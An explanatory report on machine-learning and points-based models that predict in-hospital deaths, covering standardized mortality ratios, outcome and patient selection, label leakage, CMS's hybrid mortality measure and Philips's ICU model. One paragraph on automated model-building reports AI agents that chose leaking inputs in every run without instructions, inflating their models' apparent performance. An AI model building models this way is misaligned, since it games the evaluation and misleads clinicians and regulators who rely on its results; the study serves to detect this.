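# Predicting in-hospital deaths with machine learning to compare hospitals and guide intensive care

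## Observed deaths, expected deaths and the models that link them

Hospitals differ in how many of their patients die, and regulators, insurers and hospital managers want to know how much of the difference comes from the quality of care. The raw death rate is a poor guide because a city hospital that accepts the sickest patients in its region can have a higher death rate than a small hospital that sends such patients elsewhere, even if the city hospital's care is better. Analysts therefore use risk adjustment, which accounts for differences in case mix (the age, illnesses and severity of a hospital's patients). They estimate each patient's probability of dying, add up the probabilities, and compare the total with the number of patients who died. Intensive care specialists have worked this way since the 1980s, mostly with points systems, though machine learning is now taking over part of the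 work.

### Counting deaths fairly

The dispute over raw death rates goes back to at least 1863, when Florence Nightingale published a table in which 24 London hospitals had a mortality of 90.84%. The statistician William Farr had calculated this figure by dividing a whole year's deaths by the number of patients in the beds on a single day. Iezzoni (1996), in *100 Apples Divided by 15 Red Herrings*, recounts the row that followed. Dividing by all the patients treated in the year put the rate for the general wards of 14 London hospitals at 9.7%. Even with the right denominator, the comparison was unfair because many provincial hospitals refused the dying and anyone with tuberculosis or a fever, while city hospitals took everyone. Farr's critics complained that he had ignored how ill the London patients were, though nobody at the time had a good way to measure it.

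The modern calculation divides observed deaths by expected deaths to get the standardized mortality ratio (SMR). Observed deaths are the number of patients in a defined group who died, and expected deaths are the sum of the model's predicted probabilities of death for the same patients. An SMR above 1 means that more patients died than predicted. Moralez, Amado and colleagues (2025), in *How to use intensive care unit scoring systems*, give the example of a unit where 35% of patients died against a prediction of 30%, for an SMR of 1.17.

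An SMR based on only a few patients can mean little. Suppose five patients have predicted risks of 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 40%. The risks sum to 1.0, so the expected number of deaths is one. If the patients at 15% and 40% both die, the SMR is 2.0, twice the predicted mortality, but chance alone could produce this result. Even if all five risks were exactly right and the care was ordinary, two or more patients would die about 26% of the time. Nobody would die about 31% of the time, giving an SMR of zero.

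Larger samples reduce the effect of chance on the ratio, and analysts publish confidence limits to show how much uncertainty from chance remains. But even a precise ratio can have several explanations. López-Marquez, Álvarez-Maldonado and Cerón-Díaz (2026), in *External Validation of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score-3*, followed 5,033 intensive care patients in Mexico, of whom 1,211 died. The model predicted 1,560 deaths, so the SMR was about 0.78. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that size. But the model is based on patients from 2002, and the low ratio could reflect good care, general medical progress since then, or differences between the two groups of patients that the model does not capture.

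Expected deaths are the number that would be expected if a hospital's patients had received care typical of the hospitals whose records were used to build the model. They are not the same as unavoidable deaths, and they are not quite a forecast for that hospital. A model that perfectly forecast every hospital's deaths, including those due to bad care, would give every hospital an SMR of 1, so the SMR could not reveal which hospitals had provided bad care.

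### From points systems to machine learning

Most of the methods come from the intensive care unit (ICU). *The Use of Intensive Care*, an early account of these units, describes their two roles as life support for patients whose organs are failing and close monitoring of stable patients in case they suddenly need life support. The emergency department receives patients who arrive unplanned. Staff there judge how urgent each case is, start treatment, and decide who goes home, who goes to a ward and who needs the ICU. They often have to decide before most test results are back, so a model for the emergency department has less data.

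A severity score uses points to rate how ill a patient is. The first influential one in intensive care was APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), which appeared in 1981. Its developers asked a group of experienced ICU clinicians to choose 34 physiological measurements and agree on how many points to give each abnormality. Wagner and Draper (1984), in *Acute physiology and chronic health evaluation (APACHE II) and Medicare reimbursement*, give breathing rate as an example. A rate of 12 to 24 breaths a minute scores zero, 35 to 49 scores three, and either 50 or more or five or fewer scores four. The physiology score is the sum of the points for the worst value of each measurement in the first 24 hours. A missing measurement counts as normal, on the assumption that staff would rarely fail to measure a badly abnormal value.

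In early use of the score, patients in the ICU at George Washington University's hospital averaged 16 points, while those in a community hospital's ICU averaged 7. Their diagnoses were similar, but most of the community hospital's patients were there for observation. Knaus, Draper and colleagues (1982), in *Evaluating outcome from Intensive care*, then used the system to compare mortality among 795 consecutive admissions to five ICUs. Summing up the early research, Wagner and Draper, who helped to build the score and so had reason to think well of it, report that severity on the first day accurately predicted hospital death rates that ran from 7% to 30%. Differences that large between hospitals make it dangerous to rank them by raw death rates.

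*APACHE II* (1985) cut the 34 measurements to 12, added points for age and previous health, and produced a total between 0 and 71. It used data from 5,815 admissions at 13 hospitals, and one of its stated purposes was already to compare the efficacy of intensive care between hospitals. Later versions replaced the experts' judgment with logistic regression, a statistical method that finds the weights linking a set of inputs to the odds of death. APACHE IV, published in 2006, had 142 variables and used data from 110,558 patients.

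SAPS, the Simplified Acute Physiology Score, began in France in 1984 as a shorter alternative. *A new Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)* (1993) used 17 variables and 13,152 patients from 12 countries, and supplied a method for converting the score into a probability of death in hospital. The conversion matters because points do not add up to deaths. For SAPS 3, the 2005 version, *Contemporary validation of a SAPS 3 customized version* gives the standard equation:

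log odds of death = −32.6659 + 7.3068 × ln(score + 20.5958)

The probability of death is e^(log odds) / (1 + e^(log odds)). A score of 34 corresponds to a 3% risk of death, 54 to 24% and 74 to 64%. Adding up these probabilities for a year's patients gives the expected number of deaths.

*Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* traces the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) to a European working group that met in 1994 to find a simple way of quantifying organ dysfunction. The score gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, and staff can repeat it daily. Its designers did not intend it to predict death, according to Keegan and Soares (2016) in *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality*, although high and rising scores do go with higher mortality. Researchers still use it as a predictor, and planners have written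 it into schemes for rationing intensive care. For a 2025 revision, reported in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, researchers analyzed 3.34 million ICU encounters in nine countries. Overall, 8.1% of the patients died in the ICU, with rates from 4.5% to 20.5% across the ten cohorts.

In the United States these comparisons soon reached the public. *Quality Medical Data Is Better Than Ever, Hard to Obtain* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported that the federal government had named hundreds of hospitals with abnormal death rates among patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. In December 1987 the agency running Medicare published mortality analyses for 5,971 hospitals. Federal auditors at the GAO expected the next round to be more valid, but warned that nobody had rigorously assessed how often such analyses correctly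 identified hospitals as having, or not having, problems with care. They were right to raise this concern, since a model can predict deaths more accurately without showing how often it identifies hospitals correctly.

Electronic records allowed models to take their inputs directly from hospital databases. *Automated computerized intensive care unit severity of illness* describes an early tool that took a subset of the APACHE III variables from the existing database of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, for patients admitted to six Ohio ICUs in 1996 and 1997. Once hospitals stored thousands of measurements per patient, researchers could use machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past cases and uses them to predict new ones, to choose the variables and weights. There is no sharp line between machine learning and logistic regression, but in this field the term usually suggests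 more flexible methods, such as neural networks or large collections of decision trees, which can detect curved relationships and combinations of variables that no analyst specified in advance.

### Ranking patients and getting the total right

Developers usually promote a mortality model by citing its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the five-patient example, there are six ways to pair a patient who died with a survivor. Of the two patients who died, the one at 40% ranks above all three survivors, and the one at 15% ranks above two of them but below the survivor at 30%. The model therefore orders five of the six pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

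Real models score in a similar range. Keegan and Soares list 0.88 for APACHE IV, 0.85 for SAPS 3, and 0.77 and 0.79 for the two versions of SOFA. *HQML-ICU*, a 2026 paper on predicting ICU deaths, cites values from 0.85 to 0.94 for machine learning in its review of earlier work. The review concludes that the newer methods consistently beat the traditional scores, but that the margins depend heavily on how researchers chose and tested their patients.

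AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual death rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk die. Even specialists can confuse the two. Keegan and Soares illustrate "discrimination", which AUROC measures, with a group given an 80% risk of whom 80% die, but this example describes good calibration.

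The difference is critical for an SMR. Doubling every risk in the small example, to 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80%, leaves the patients in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But the expected deaths rise from one to two, so the SMR falls from 2.0 to 1.0.

Published equations can disagree in this way. *Contemporary validation of a SAPS 3 customized version* compares the standard SAPS 3 equation with a customized one in patients from Brazil and Uruguay. Both equations convert the same score into a probability of death that rises with every point, so they rank patients identically and have the same AUROC. But a patient with 74 points has a 64% risk of death by the standard equation and 55% by the customized one. If 60 out of 100 such patients died, the hospital's SMR would be 0.94 by the standard equation, which is better than expected, and 1.10 by the customized one, which is worse than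 expected.

Some machine learning practices make this worse. One of the highest AUROCs in the *HQML-ICU* review, 0.918, comes from a study that randomly discarded survivors until they no longer outnumbered the patients who died. Unless it is corrected afterwards, a model trained on such a sample will overstate the risk of nearly everyone in an ordinary ICU, where most patients survive. Its expected deaths will be too high, so even a poorly performing hospital could have a misleadingly low SMR.

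### Three uses of one prediction

The same predicted risks are used to compare hospitals, explain deaths and make decisions about individual patients, but a model that is adequate for one of these uses can fail at another.

Comparing hospitals, or benchmarking, is the use that requires the least accuracy from individual predictions, because only the totals count. Keegan and Soares imagine 1,000 patients, each with a 90% predicted risk of death. On average, 100 of them will survive, so 100 survivors would support the model, even though its prediction may look wrong for each of them. But the errors must cancel out equally well in every hospital being compared.

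A model can predict deaths without identifying their causes. Analysts often try to explain deaths using feature importance, but this only measures how much a model's predictions depend on each input. Mechanical ventilation, for example, is an input to both APACHE IV and SAPS 3. It helps to predict death because doctors ventilate patients who are already gravely ill, so its weight in the model is not evidence that removing ventilators would save lives. Less familiar inputs are much easier to mistake for causes.

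Guiding decisions about individual patients is the most demanding use of a severity score. Moralez and colleagues say the scores should not be used for triage (deciding who gets treatment or a bed first) or to guide the goals of a patient's care. One exception in medicine is MELD, a score that helps doctors allocate livers for transplant, although Keegan and Soares note that this has its problems. Part of the difficulty is that any single prediction is uncertain. But even an exact prediction would not be enough to decide who should have an ICU bed, because two patients may each have a 40% risk of death, and the bed might halve that risk for one and do nothing for the other.

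Surveys of the field can pass over these distinctions. Roy, Minar and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Applications In Healthcare*, cover all three uses in one paragraph. They write that machine learning predicts expected mortality effectively, so comparing it with the actual rate reveals the discrepancy; that feature importance can determine the factors responsible; and that such models helped to allocate scarce resources during the Covid-19 pandemic. The first claim, examined from here on, is the usual argument for using machine learning to compare hospitals. Roy and colleagues give no reference for it. The machine-learning studies they list nearby mostly predict death within a single group of patients, such as those with Covid-19, burns or acute kidney injury. A model can rank kidney patients by risk very well and still mispredict the total number of deaths in a whole hospital.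 Even a correct total would not explain why more patients died than the model predicted.

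## Choosing the patients, the outcome and the inputs

Anyone fitting a model first has to decide which deaths to count, which patients to include, and which patient data to use as inputs. These choices can change a hospital's SMR even when its care stays the same, and a better algorithm cannot undo their effect.

### Which deaths count

The outcome can be death in the ICU, death in hospital, or death within a fixed period (usually 30 days) wherever it happens. Death in the ICU is the easiest to distort, because a unit that moves dying patients to a ward records fewer deaths. This outcome also needs a rule for borderline cases. *Electronic Health Records* (2025), which uses the public MIMIC-III database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, counts a death within six hours of entering or leaving the unit as an ICU death.

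In-hospital mortality includes deaths on the wards, but it depends on when patients leave the hospital. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients, the model predicts 100 deaths, and 100 patients die in the hospital, so the SMR is 1.0. The next year, equally ill patients arrive, but the hospital sends 20 dying patients to nursing homes or other hospitals in their last days. Only 80 now die in the hospital, while the model still predicts 100 deaths, so the SMR falls to 0.8 although nobody has lived longer. A 30-day count would include all 100 deaths if they occurred within 30 days of admission.

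Kahn, Kramer and Rubenfeld demonstrated the effect in a 2007 simulation. When they relabelled randomly chosen patients in real ICU records as transferred out alive, the units' SMRs fell. The problem also occurs in practice. In *Severity of illness scoring systems in the intensive care unit*, Keegan, Gajic and Afessa (2011) describe a Cleveland program that compared local ICUs using APACHE III. Changing discharge practices and the failure to recalibrate the model compromised the results. They also cite a California study that linked transfers between acute hospitals to deaths soon after discharge and recommended using 30-day mortality for the SMR.

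Early discharge can distort the model as well as the count of deaths. If hospitals routinely send severely ill patients home to die and the database records them as survivors, a model trained on those records will underestimate the risk of death for similar patients elsewhere.

Transfers also make it harder to decide which hospital should be held responsible for a death. *Comparing hospital mortality*, a 2012 Norwegian study of heart attack, stroke and hip fracture, concluded that comparisons can mislead if they count only in-hospital deaths or leave out transferred patients. It recommended counting deaths within 30 days, in or out of hospital, and dividing each death among the hospitals in proportion to the time the patient spent in each. If a patient spends three days in one hospital and nine in another before dying, the first is assigned a quarter of the death and the second three quarters.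 This avoids counting a death twice, but time spent is a crude guide to responsibility, because a missed diagnosis in the first hour may matter more than the nine days at the second hospital.

The 30-day outcome also has drawbacks. It requires a reliable record of deaths outside the hospital, and it counts a patient who dies in intensive care on day 35 as a survivor. Some of the deaths it adds have little to do with the hospital. For judging hospitals, these problems are smaller than the problem with in-hospital mortality, which a hospital can lower by discharging people sooner.

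Even a good definition doesn't help if the records are wrong. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) dropped two of 14 Chinese hospitals from *LeakBench*, a study of automated model-building, because those hospitals' recorded mortality was implausibly low.

### Which patients count

Counting every admission separately can dilute a hospital's death rate, because a patient admitted five times in a year survives at least four of those admissions. If the outcome is death within 30 days, the same death can also be counted twice, as when a patient is admitted on the 1st, readmitted on the 10th and dies on the 20th. One solution is to pick one admission per patient at random. Always picking the last would select the admissions that ended in death, and dropping readmissions could hide the effects of discharging patients too early.

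The deaths of patients admitted for palliative care are usually not failures of treatment. Maryland's official measure, as described in CRISP's *QBR Mortality User Guide RY25* (2024), excludes hospice patients and, except in selected diagnosis groups, palliative care discharges. It also excludes transfers to other acute hospitals, the practice that the Norwegian study warned about. It is reasonable to exclude patients who arrived with a plan for comfort care, but the measure should count the death of a patient who came in for routine surgery, had a complication and then moved to palliative care. Basing the exclusion on the plan of care at arrival would therefore be fairest, and would also make it harder to influence through coding.

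A measure that starts at inpatient admission misses people who die in the emergency department before being admitted, so two hospitals with the same deaths can get different results if one admits patients sooner. Other patients reach the ICU but die before staff have taken many measurements. Traditional scores treat missing values as normal, which can give these patients a misleadingly low risk. Including them therefore leads analysts to underestimate expected deaths, while excluding them leaves out some of the earliest deaths.

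Such rules can remove most of the ICU stays in a dataset. In *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017) used MIMIC-III to create a standard set of patients for comparing algorithms, which machine-learning researchers have widely copied. They started with more than 60,000 ICU stays. They first removed patients under 18 and all hospital admissions with several ICU stays or a transfer between units, which left 42,276 stays. For the task of predicting death in hospital, they then removed stays that lasted under 48 hours, had an unknown length or had no observations in the first 48 hours. That left 21,139 stays, of which 2,797 (13.23%) ended in death.

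The 48-hour rule follows from the design of the task. Most earlier models used the first 12 to 24 hours of data, but Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to detect changes in a patient's condition, so they used 48 hours, as a 2012 competition had done. A model that reads 48 hours of data cannot fairly predict the death of someone who died at hour 30. The rule therefore removes three groups:

- patients who died in the ICU within two days;
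- patients who recovered quickly, such as those who needed only a night of monitoring after surgery;
- patients who left for a ward within two days, including any who later died there.

Figures from *Representation Before Training* (2026) give a rough idea of how many patients a 48-hour rule removes. Of 16,529 hospitalizations that included an ICU stay, 209 ended in death between 24 and 48 hours after hospital admission. At hour 48, 8,488 of the patients were not in an ICU. These hours run from hospital admission, so the numbers do not apply exactly to a rule that counts from ICU admission, but they suggest that such a rule mostly removes people who were going to survive.

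Fewer patients die early, but those deaths matter most for judging emergency care. Two hospitals might each admit 100 similar patients to intensive care and lose 10 of them. At the first, treatment starts late and eight patients die within 48 hours, while at the second only two die that early. The 48-hour rule excludes these early deaths, leaving two deaths at the first hospital and eight at the second, so the first looks much safer even though it starts treatment late.

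The dataset can still be used to compare algorithms, since they are all tested on the same patients, but findings from a model built on it may not apply to ICU patients in general. *LLM4EHR* (2026) still applies the rule to MIMIC-IV, the successor database, and keeps only the first ICU stay of each hospital admission. Its outcome is death at any point before hospital discharge, so a patient who leaves the ICU, returns and dies counts as a death for the first stay.

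### Prediction time and leakage

The prediction time is when the model makes its prediction, and the model may use only information available by then. On arrival, staff may know little more than a patient's age, sex and reason for coming. Triage adds vital signs. Twenty-four hours after ICU admission, the record also contains laboratory results, treatments and some sign of how the patient has responded. Waiting usually makes prediction easier, but it leaves less time to act and excludes more of the patients who die early.

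Leakage occurs when an input reveals the outcome, most often because staff recorded it after the prediction time. Diagnosis codes are a common source. Hospitals assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), largely for billing, and finalize them after discharge. A patient might arrive with unexplained abdominal pain, turn out to have appendicitis, develop septic shock and die after a cardiac arrest. The final list of codes would include the appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest, none of which the doctor in the emergency department knew about when the patient arrived.

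Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how much diagnostic codes reveal about whether a patient died. They trained three kinds of model on 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV using only the codes, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. The AUROCs for death in hospital were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that used far more of the record. The most important codes included cardiac arrest, brain death, palliative care and do-not-resuscitate status. A model that relies on a code such as brain death is no use to a doctor, who would already know the outcome.

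One of the models also gave surprising weight to the code for a superficial injury of the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians may record minor conditions more often when a patient is stable, so the code could indicate how much attention staff had to spare.

The mistake is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed frequently cited studies that used MIMIC data to predict events within an admission, and 37 of 92 (40.2%) included that admission's ICD codes as inputs. According to the documentation for both versions of the database, these codes are assigned after discharge. Codes from earlier visits, for conditions such as diabetes, are safe to use.

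Length of stay can also leak information about the outcome. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier version of their model had received the total length of each ICU stay. That length isn't known at 48 hours, and longer stays in their data were associated with a higher risk of death. They removed the input and replaced all their earlier results.

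A time limit on the inputs prevents many leaks, but not all. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) treats the first 48 hours as "leakage-safe" because comfort-care orders, withdrawal of treatment and the laboratory patterns of dying patients tend to come near the end of a stay. But some patients reach that point within 48 hours. If a doctor writes a comfort-care order at hour 20, a model that predicts death at hour 24 mostly detects a decision the staff and family have already made.

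*Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the similar example of predicting death when staff disconnect a ventilator at the family's request. It suggests widening the outcome to include contact with or transfer to palliative care, so that the model predicts the decision as well as the death. That may suit a bedside warning system, but it would be a poor outcome for comparing hospitals, because a hospital that offered palliative care to more of its patients would appear to have worse results.

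Automated model-building makes these checks more important. Bao and colleagues gave AI agents a set of inputs that included leaking ones and let the agents choose which to use. DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra each chose leaking inputs in all ten runs when given no further instructions, but in none of ten when told to predict at the time of admission. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided them in both conditions. Deleting inputs with suspicious names did not solve the problem, because an input with an ordinary name, such as "risk score", can include length of stay. Someone has to trace each input to its source and check when staff recorded it.

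Leaks may be hard to detect from the AUROC. In tests by Bao and colleagues, they raised it only slightly but had a large effect on the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the patients a model flags die. In the hospital data on which they based their artificial test set, adding procedures, length of stay and diagnoses made after admission raised the AUPRC from 0.242 to 0.444. An analyst who saw only the higher figure could easily conclude that the model had improved.

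### Bedside prediction and hospital comparison need different inputs

A doctor assessing a patient's risk after a day in the ICU should use everything known by then, including whether the patient needed a ventilator or vasopressors (drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure). But using the same inputs to compare hospitals can hide poor care.

Suppose two hospitals each admit 100 patients whose risk of death on arrival is 20%. The first treats them promptly and 20 die. The second is slow to give antibiotics and fluids, its patients deteriorate during the first day, and 30 die. A model that uses only the patients' condition on arrival predicts 20 deaths at each hospital, so the SMRs are 1.0 and 1.5. A model that uses the worst measurements from the first 24 hours also takes in the deterioration at the second hospital. If it predicts 20 deaths at the first hospital and 30 at the second,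 both have an SMR of 1.0. This model may well have the higher AUROC, but its SMRs don't show the second hospital's 10 excess deaths.

Dropping every sign of treatment would be unfair to referral centers. They receive patients who are already on ventilators, and ignoring this would make their expected deaths too low. The model should exclude a sign of treatment only if the hospital's own care could have affected it.

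| Information | Predicting one patient's risk at 24 hours | Comparing hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| First blood pressure on arrival | Use | Use |
| Ventilation started before arrival | Use | Use |
| Ventilation or vasopressors started on the first day | Use | Avoid: the need may result from poor early care |
| Comfort-care order on the first day | Treat separately: the decision has already been made | Avoid, unless the plan existed before arrival |
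| Infection caught in hospital on day five | Not yet known | Avoid: it may result from poor care |
| Diagnosis coded after discharge | Not yet known | Use only if the patient had the condition on arrival |

The last row shows an important difference. Analysts compare hospitals after the patients have left, so they can use a diagnosis entered late if the patient had the condition on arrival. Keegan and colleagues warned that administrative data did not separate such conditions from later complications. Some records now have a present-on-admission flag to separate them. Without it, a hospital that causes many infections also raises its own expected deaths.

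Among the ICU scores, APACHE IV uses data from the first day in the unit, while SAPS 3 and the Mortality Probability Model (MPM0-III) use data from within an hour of ICU admission, before the unit's care has had much time to affect them. All three include mechanical ventilation as an input. Keegan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.82 for MPM0-III, lower than for SAPS 3 or APACHE IV. APACHE IV also ranked patients by risk better than MPM0-III in a test on 11,300 patients in California. Timing may explain only part of the gap between these two scores, because APACHE IV also distinguishes 116 reasons for admission, compared with five in MPM0-III, and uses ten laboratory measurements, while MPM0-III uses none.

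Early measurements are subject to lead-time bias when treatment begins before they are taken. A patient whom the emergency department has spent six hours stabilizing can reach the ICU with nearly normal blood pressure and look healthier than they are, which makes the ICU's expected deaths too low. Another patient might reach the ICU very ill after deteriorating on a ward for three days because nobody noticed an infection. A comparison of ICUs should adjust for how ill that patient was on reaching the ICU, but a comparison of whole hospitals should adjust only for the patient's condition on arrival at the hospital.

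### The US hybrid hospital-wide mortality measure

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, has had to settle most of these questions for its hybrid hospital-wide mortality measure, which combines insurance claims with clinical data from hospitals' electronic records. It counts deaths from any cause within 30 days of admission, in or out of hospital, so discharging a patient early does not remove a death from the count.

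The National Quality Forum's review of the proposal, *Measure Worksheet*, gives the original rules for choosing patients. The measure covers Medicare patients aged 65 to 94 and uses one random admission per patient per year. It excludes patients who discharged themselves against medical advice, and admissions for certain injuries, including burns and spinal cord damage. CMS leaves out patients over 94 because survival may be less likely to be their main goal, though it acknowledges that many elderly patients do want to survive beyond 30 days.

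The clinical inputs, set out in CMS's specification of the *Core Clinical Data Elements*, are four vital signs and six laboratory results:

- heart rate, systolic blood pressure, temperature and oxygen saturation;
- bicarbonate, creatinine, sodium, hematocrit, platelet count and white blood cell count.

To capture the patient's condition on arrival, the measure uses only the first value of each vital sign and laboratory test. For discharges from July 2025 through June 2026, if the hospital measured a patient in the emergency department or another outpatient area, it uses the first values from the 24 hours before inpatient admission. For patients admitted directly to a ward, it uses the first vital signs within two hours of admission and the first laboratory results within 24 hours. The inputs do not include ventilator use, vasopressors or the worst values from the first day.

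CMS calculates each hospital's results. Hospitals send it the ten clinical values with linking variables, mainly the hospital's certification number, the patient's Medicare identifier, and the admission and discharge dates. CMS uses the linking variables to match each record to the patient's claim, and adds the clinical values to the risk adjustment it already performs with claims data.

Missing laboratory results are a weakness. In the developers' test data from 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals, 15–50% of admissions in the surgical groups lacked them. The developers filled each gap with a random value from the normal range. They argued that most of these patients were having planned surgery and had been tested in the weeks before, so very abnormal results were unlikely. That is plausible for planned operations, but filling gaps with normal values would understate the risk of any emergency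 patient whose tests were missing.

Submission was still voluntary for discharges from July 2024 through June 2025, according to CMS's *HQR System Now Accepting Hybrid HWR and Hybrid HWM Measure Data* (2025). It became mandatory for discharges from July 2025 through June 2026, with a deadline of October 1, 2026. According to Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program* (2026), a hospital must submit data for at least 70% of the relevant discharges, with no more than two vital signs and two laboratory results missing. Otherwise it loses a quarter of its annual payment update. A hospital that meets these requirements avoids the penalty even if its mortality is high.

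CMS has already changed the inputs for discharges from July 2026 onward. A new flag identifies patients who received oxygen shortly before or during their emergency department stay, because oxygen can make a very ill patient's saturation look healthy. This corrects a small case of lead-time bias. The other main change is that CMS now accepts the first valid result from any point in the hospital encounter, to help hospitals meet the reporting thresholds. This may work against the measure's purpose, because a first creatinine result from the third day can reflect the hospital's care as well as the patient's condition on arrival. The effect may be small, since most patients have their blood tested early.

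## Fitting a model: severity scores, regression and machine learning compared

After choosing the patients, outcome and inputs, an analyst needs a method that turns each patient's inputs into a probability of death. Papers on mortality prediction are mostly about this step, and with enough data the newer methods tend to rank patients by risk more accurately. But the gain is often smaller than the published AUROCs suggest, and for comparing hospitals it can matter less than how a model handles missing or inconsistently recorded data.

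### From inputs to a probability

Logistic regression, the method behind APACHE IV and SAPS 3, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

log odds of death = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

The x's are the patient's inputs, the b's are weights fitted to the outcomes of past patients, and b₀ is a constant. The log odds convert into a probability as in SAPS 3.

Verplancke, Van Looy and colleagues (2008), in *Support vector machine versus logistic regression modeling for prediction of hospital mortality*, published a full set of weights for patients with blood cancers in a Belgian ICU. Consider a patient with a high-grade cancer, a prothrombin time (a measure of clotting) of 60% and an oxygenation ratio of 200, with none of the model's other risk factors. The log odds are:

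−0.457 + 0.670 − (0.016 × 60) − (0.003 × 200) = −1.347

This is a 21% risk of death. Ventilation on the first day adds 1.414 to the log odds, which raises the risk to 52%. If the patient also had active disease, very few platelets and high urea, the risk would be 83% without ventilation and 95% with it. Ventilation multiplies the odds of death by about four in both cases, but it adds fewer percentage points when the risk is already high.

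Plain logistic regression assumes that each extra unit of an input changes the log odds by the same amount. That is wrong for something like temperature, where both very low and very high values are dangerous. Analysts can work around this by hand, as Verplancke and colleagues did when they split urea into three bands. A generalized additive model (GAM) does it automatically by replacing each weight with a curve:

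log odds of death = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The computer estimates the shape of each curve from the data, with a penalty that keeps it smooth. APACHE's points for breathing rate, which are zero in the middle and higher at both ends, are a rough version of such a curve drawn by experts. Anyone can plot a GAM's curves and check whether they make medical sense. A basic GAM still treats inputs separately, so the analyst has to specify any combinations that matter.

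Decision trees find combinations of inputs without the analyst having to specify them. A tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation) is above some level and then whether the patient is on vasopressors. Gradient boosting starts with the average risk, fits a small tree to the errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the prediction, and repeats this hundreds of times. The final total is the predicted log odds of death. XGBoost and LightGBM are popular programs for gradient boosting. A random forest also uses many trees, but it grows them independently on random samples of the data and averages their predictions. Models with hundreds of trees are too large to read, so analysts rely on summaries such as SHAP values to see which inputs mattered.

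Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a curved function after each layer. For data that change over time, a recurrent network processes the record hour by hour and keeps a running numerical summary, which the last layer converts into a probability. It can therefore distinguish falling blood pressure from rising blood pressure, even when the average is the same. The best-known recurrent network is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). *HQML-ICU* reports AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.87 for the LSTMs that Harutyunyan and colleagues tested on their MIMIC-III benchmark. Some networks also include a separate term for the hospital.

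Language models and other foundation models treat the record as text or as a long sequence of coded events. Developers first train the model on many records, typically to predict what comes next, then adapt it to predict death. *LLM4EHR* is a 2026 example. Such models can use doctors' notes, which the other methods mostly do not use. That may help at the bedside, but it is a risk when comparing hospitals, because notes contain the staff's view of the patient's chances and every hospital writes them differently.

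### Missing values

These methods also differ in what they do when a measurement is missing:

| Method | Usual treatment of a missing value |
|---|---|
| Severity score | Counts it as normal |
| Logistic regression or GAM | Cannot run with a gap, so the analyst drops the patient, fills in an estimate or adds an input that marks the gap |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Send the patient down whichever branch worked best for similar gaps in past data |
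| Recurrent network | Carries the last value forward, often with a marker for hours without a measurement |
| Language or event-sequence model | Leaves the measurement out of the sequence |

Measurements are rarely missing by chance. Doctors order a lactate test when they suspect that a patient is in shock, so patients without a result are often less ill. A model can improve its predictions by using whether a test was done, but the number of deaths it predicts for each hospital then depends partly on that hospital's testing habits. If one hospital tests everyone and another tests only patients who look ill, the same healthy patient could have a different predicted risk at each.

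### The Philips model

The Dutch health technology company Philips sells hospitals remote support for their intensive care units through its eICU program. From 2005 it sent these hospitals benchmarking reports based on APACHE. It then used their records to build a replacement, the Philips Critical Care Outcome Prediction Model, and announced in a 2021 white paper that it planned to offer them the new model for benchmarking.

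*Improving ICU Risk Predictive Models Through Automation* (2023) describes a generalized additive model (GAM) that uses data from the first 24 hours in the unit. The developers kept 509,586 of 572,985 adult ICU stays from 2017 and 2018, and randomly assigned 305,590 to development and 203,996 to validation. The model's AUROC for death in hospital was 0.90, compared with 0.86 for APACHE IV. For death in the ICU, it was 0.925, compared with 0.88 for APACHE IV.

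The comparison gives the new model an advantage, because its developers fitted it to recent patients from the same units they tested it on, while APACHE's equations came from other patients. So it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the curves. In *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality*, van Schaik, Liu and colleagues (2021) report a similar gap, 0.923 against 0.882, between a GAM for the same purpose and an unnamed older model. They say both models used the same data and features, which would suggest that the method itself helped.

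Some of the inputs listed in the white paper are better suited to prediction than to benchmarking, such as whether the patient was on a ventilator at hour 24 and the last coma score recorded by then. A unit's own care can affect both, so adjusting for them could hide the effects of poor treatment on the first day.

The model also can't score patients who are missing their height, weight or any of the common blood tests, though it has a "missing" category for lactate, albumin and two blood-gas measurements. Of nearly 4.2 million stays between 2004 and 2019, 14.3% received no prediction. APACHE IVa, the older of the two APACHE versions that Philips used, left a similar share without a prediction of hospital mortality. The SMR excludes patients without a prediction, so it would miss some of the deaths in a unit that often fails to weigh patients who die quickly.

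In-hospital deaths across Philips's customers were 0.74 times the number expected under APACHE IVa and 1.02 times the number expected under the new model. This improvement is unsurprising because any model fitted to a group of hospitals will give an SMR close to 1 for the group as a whole. Refitting an older score, as French researchers did with SAPS II, can have the same effect.

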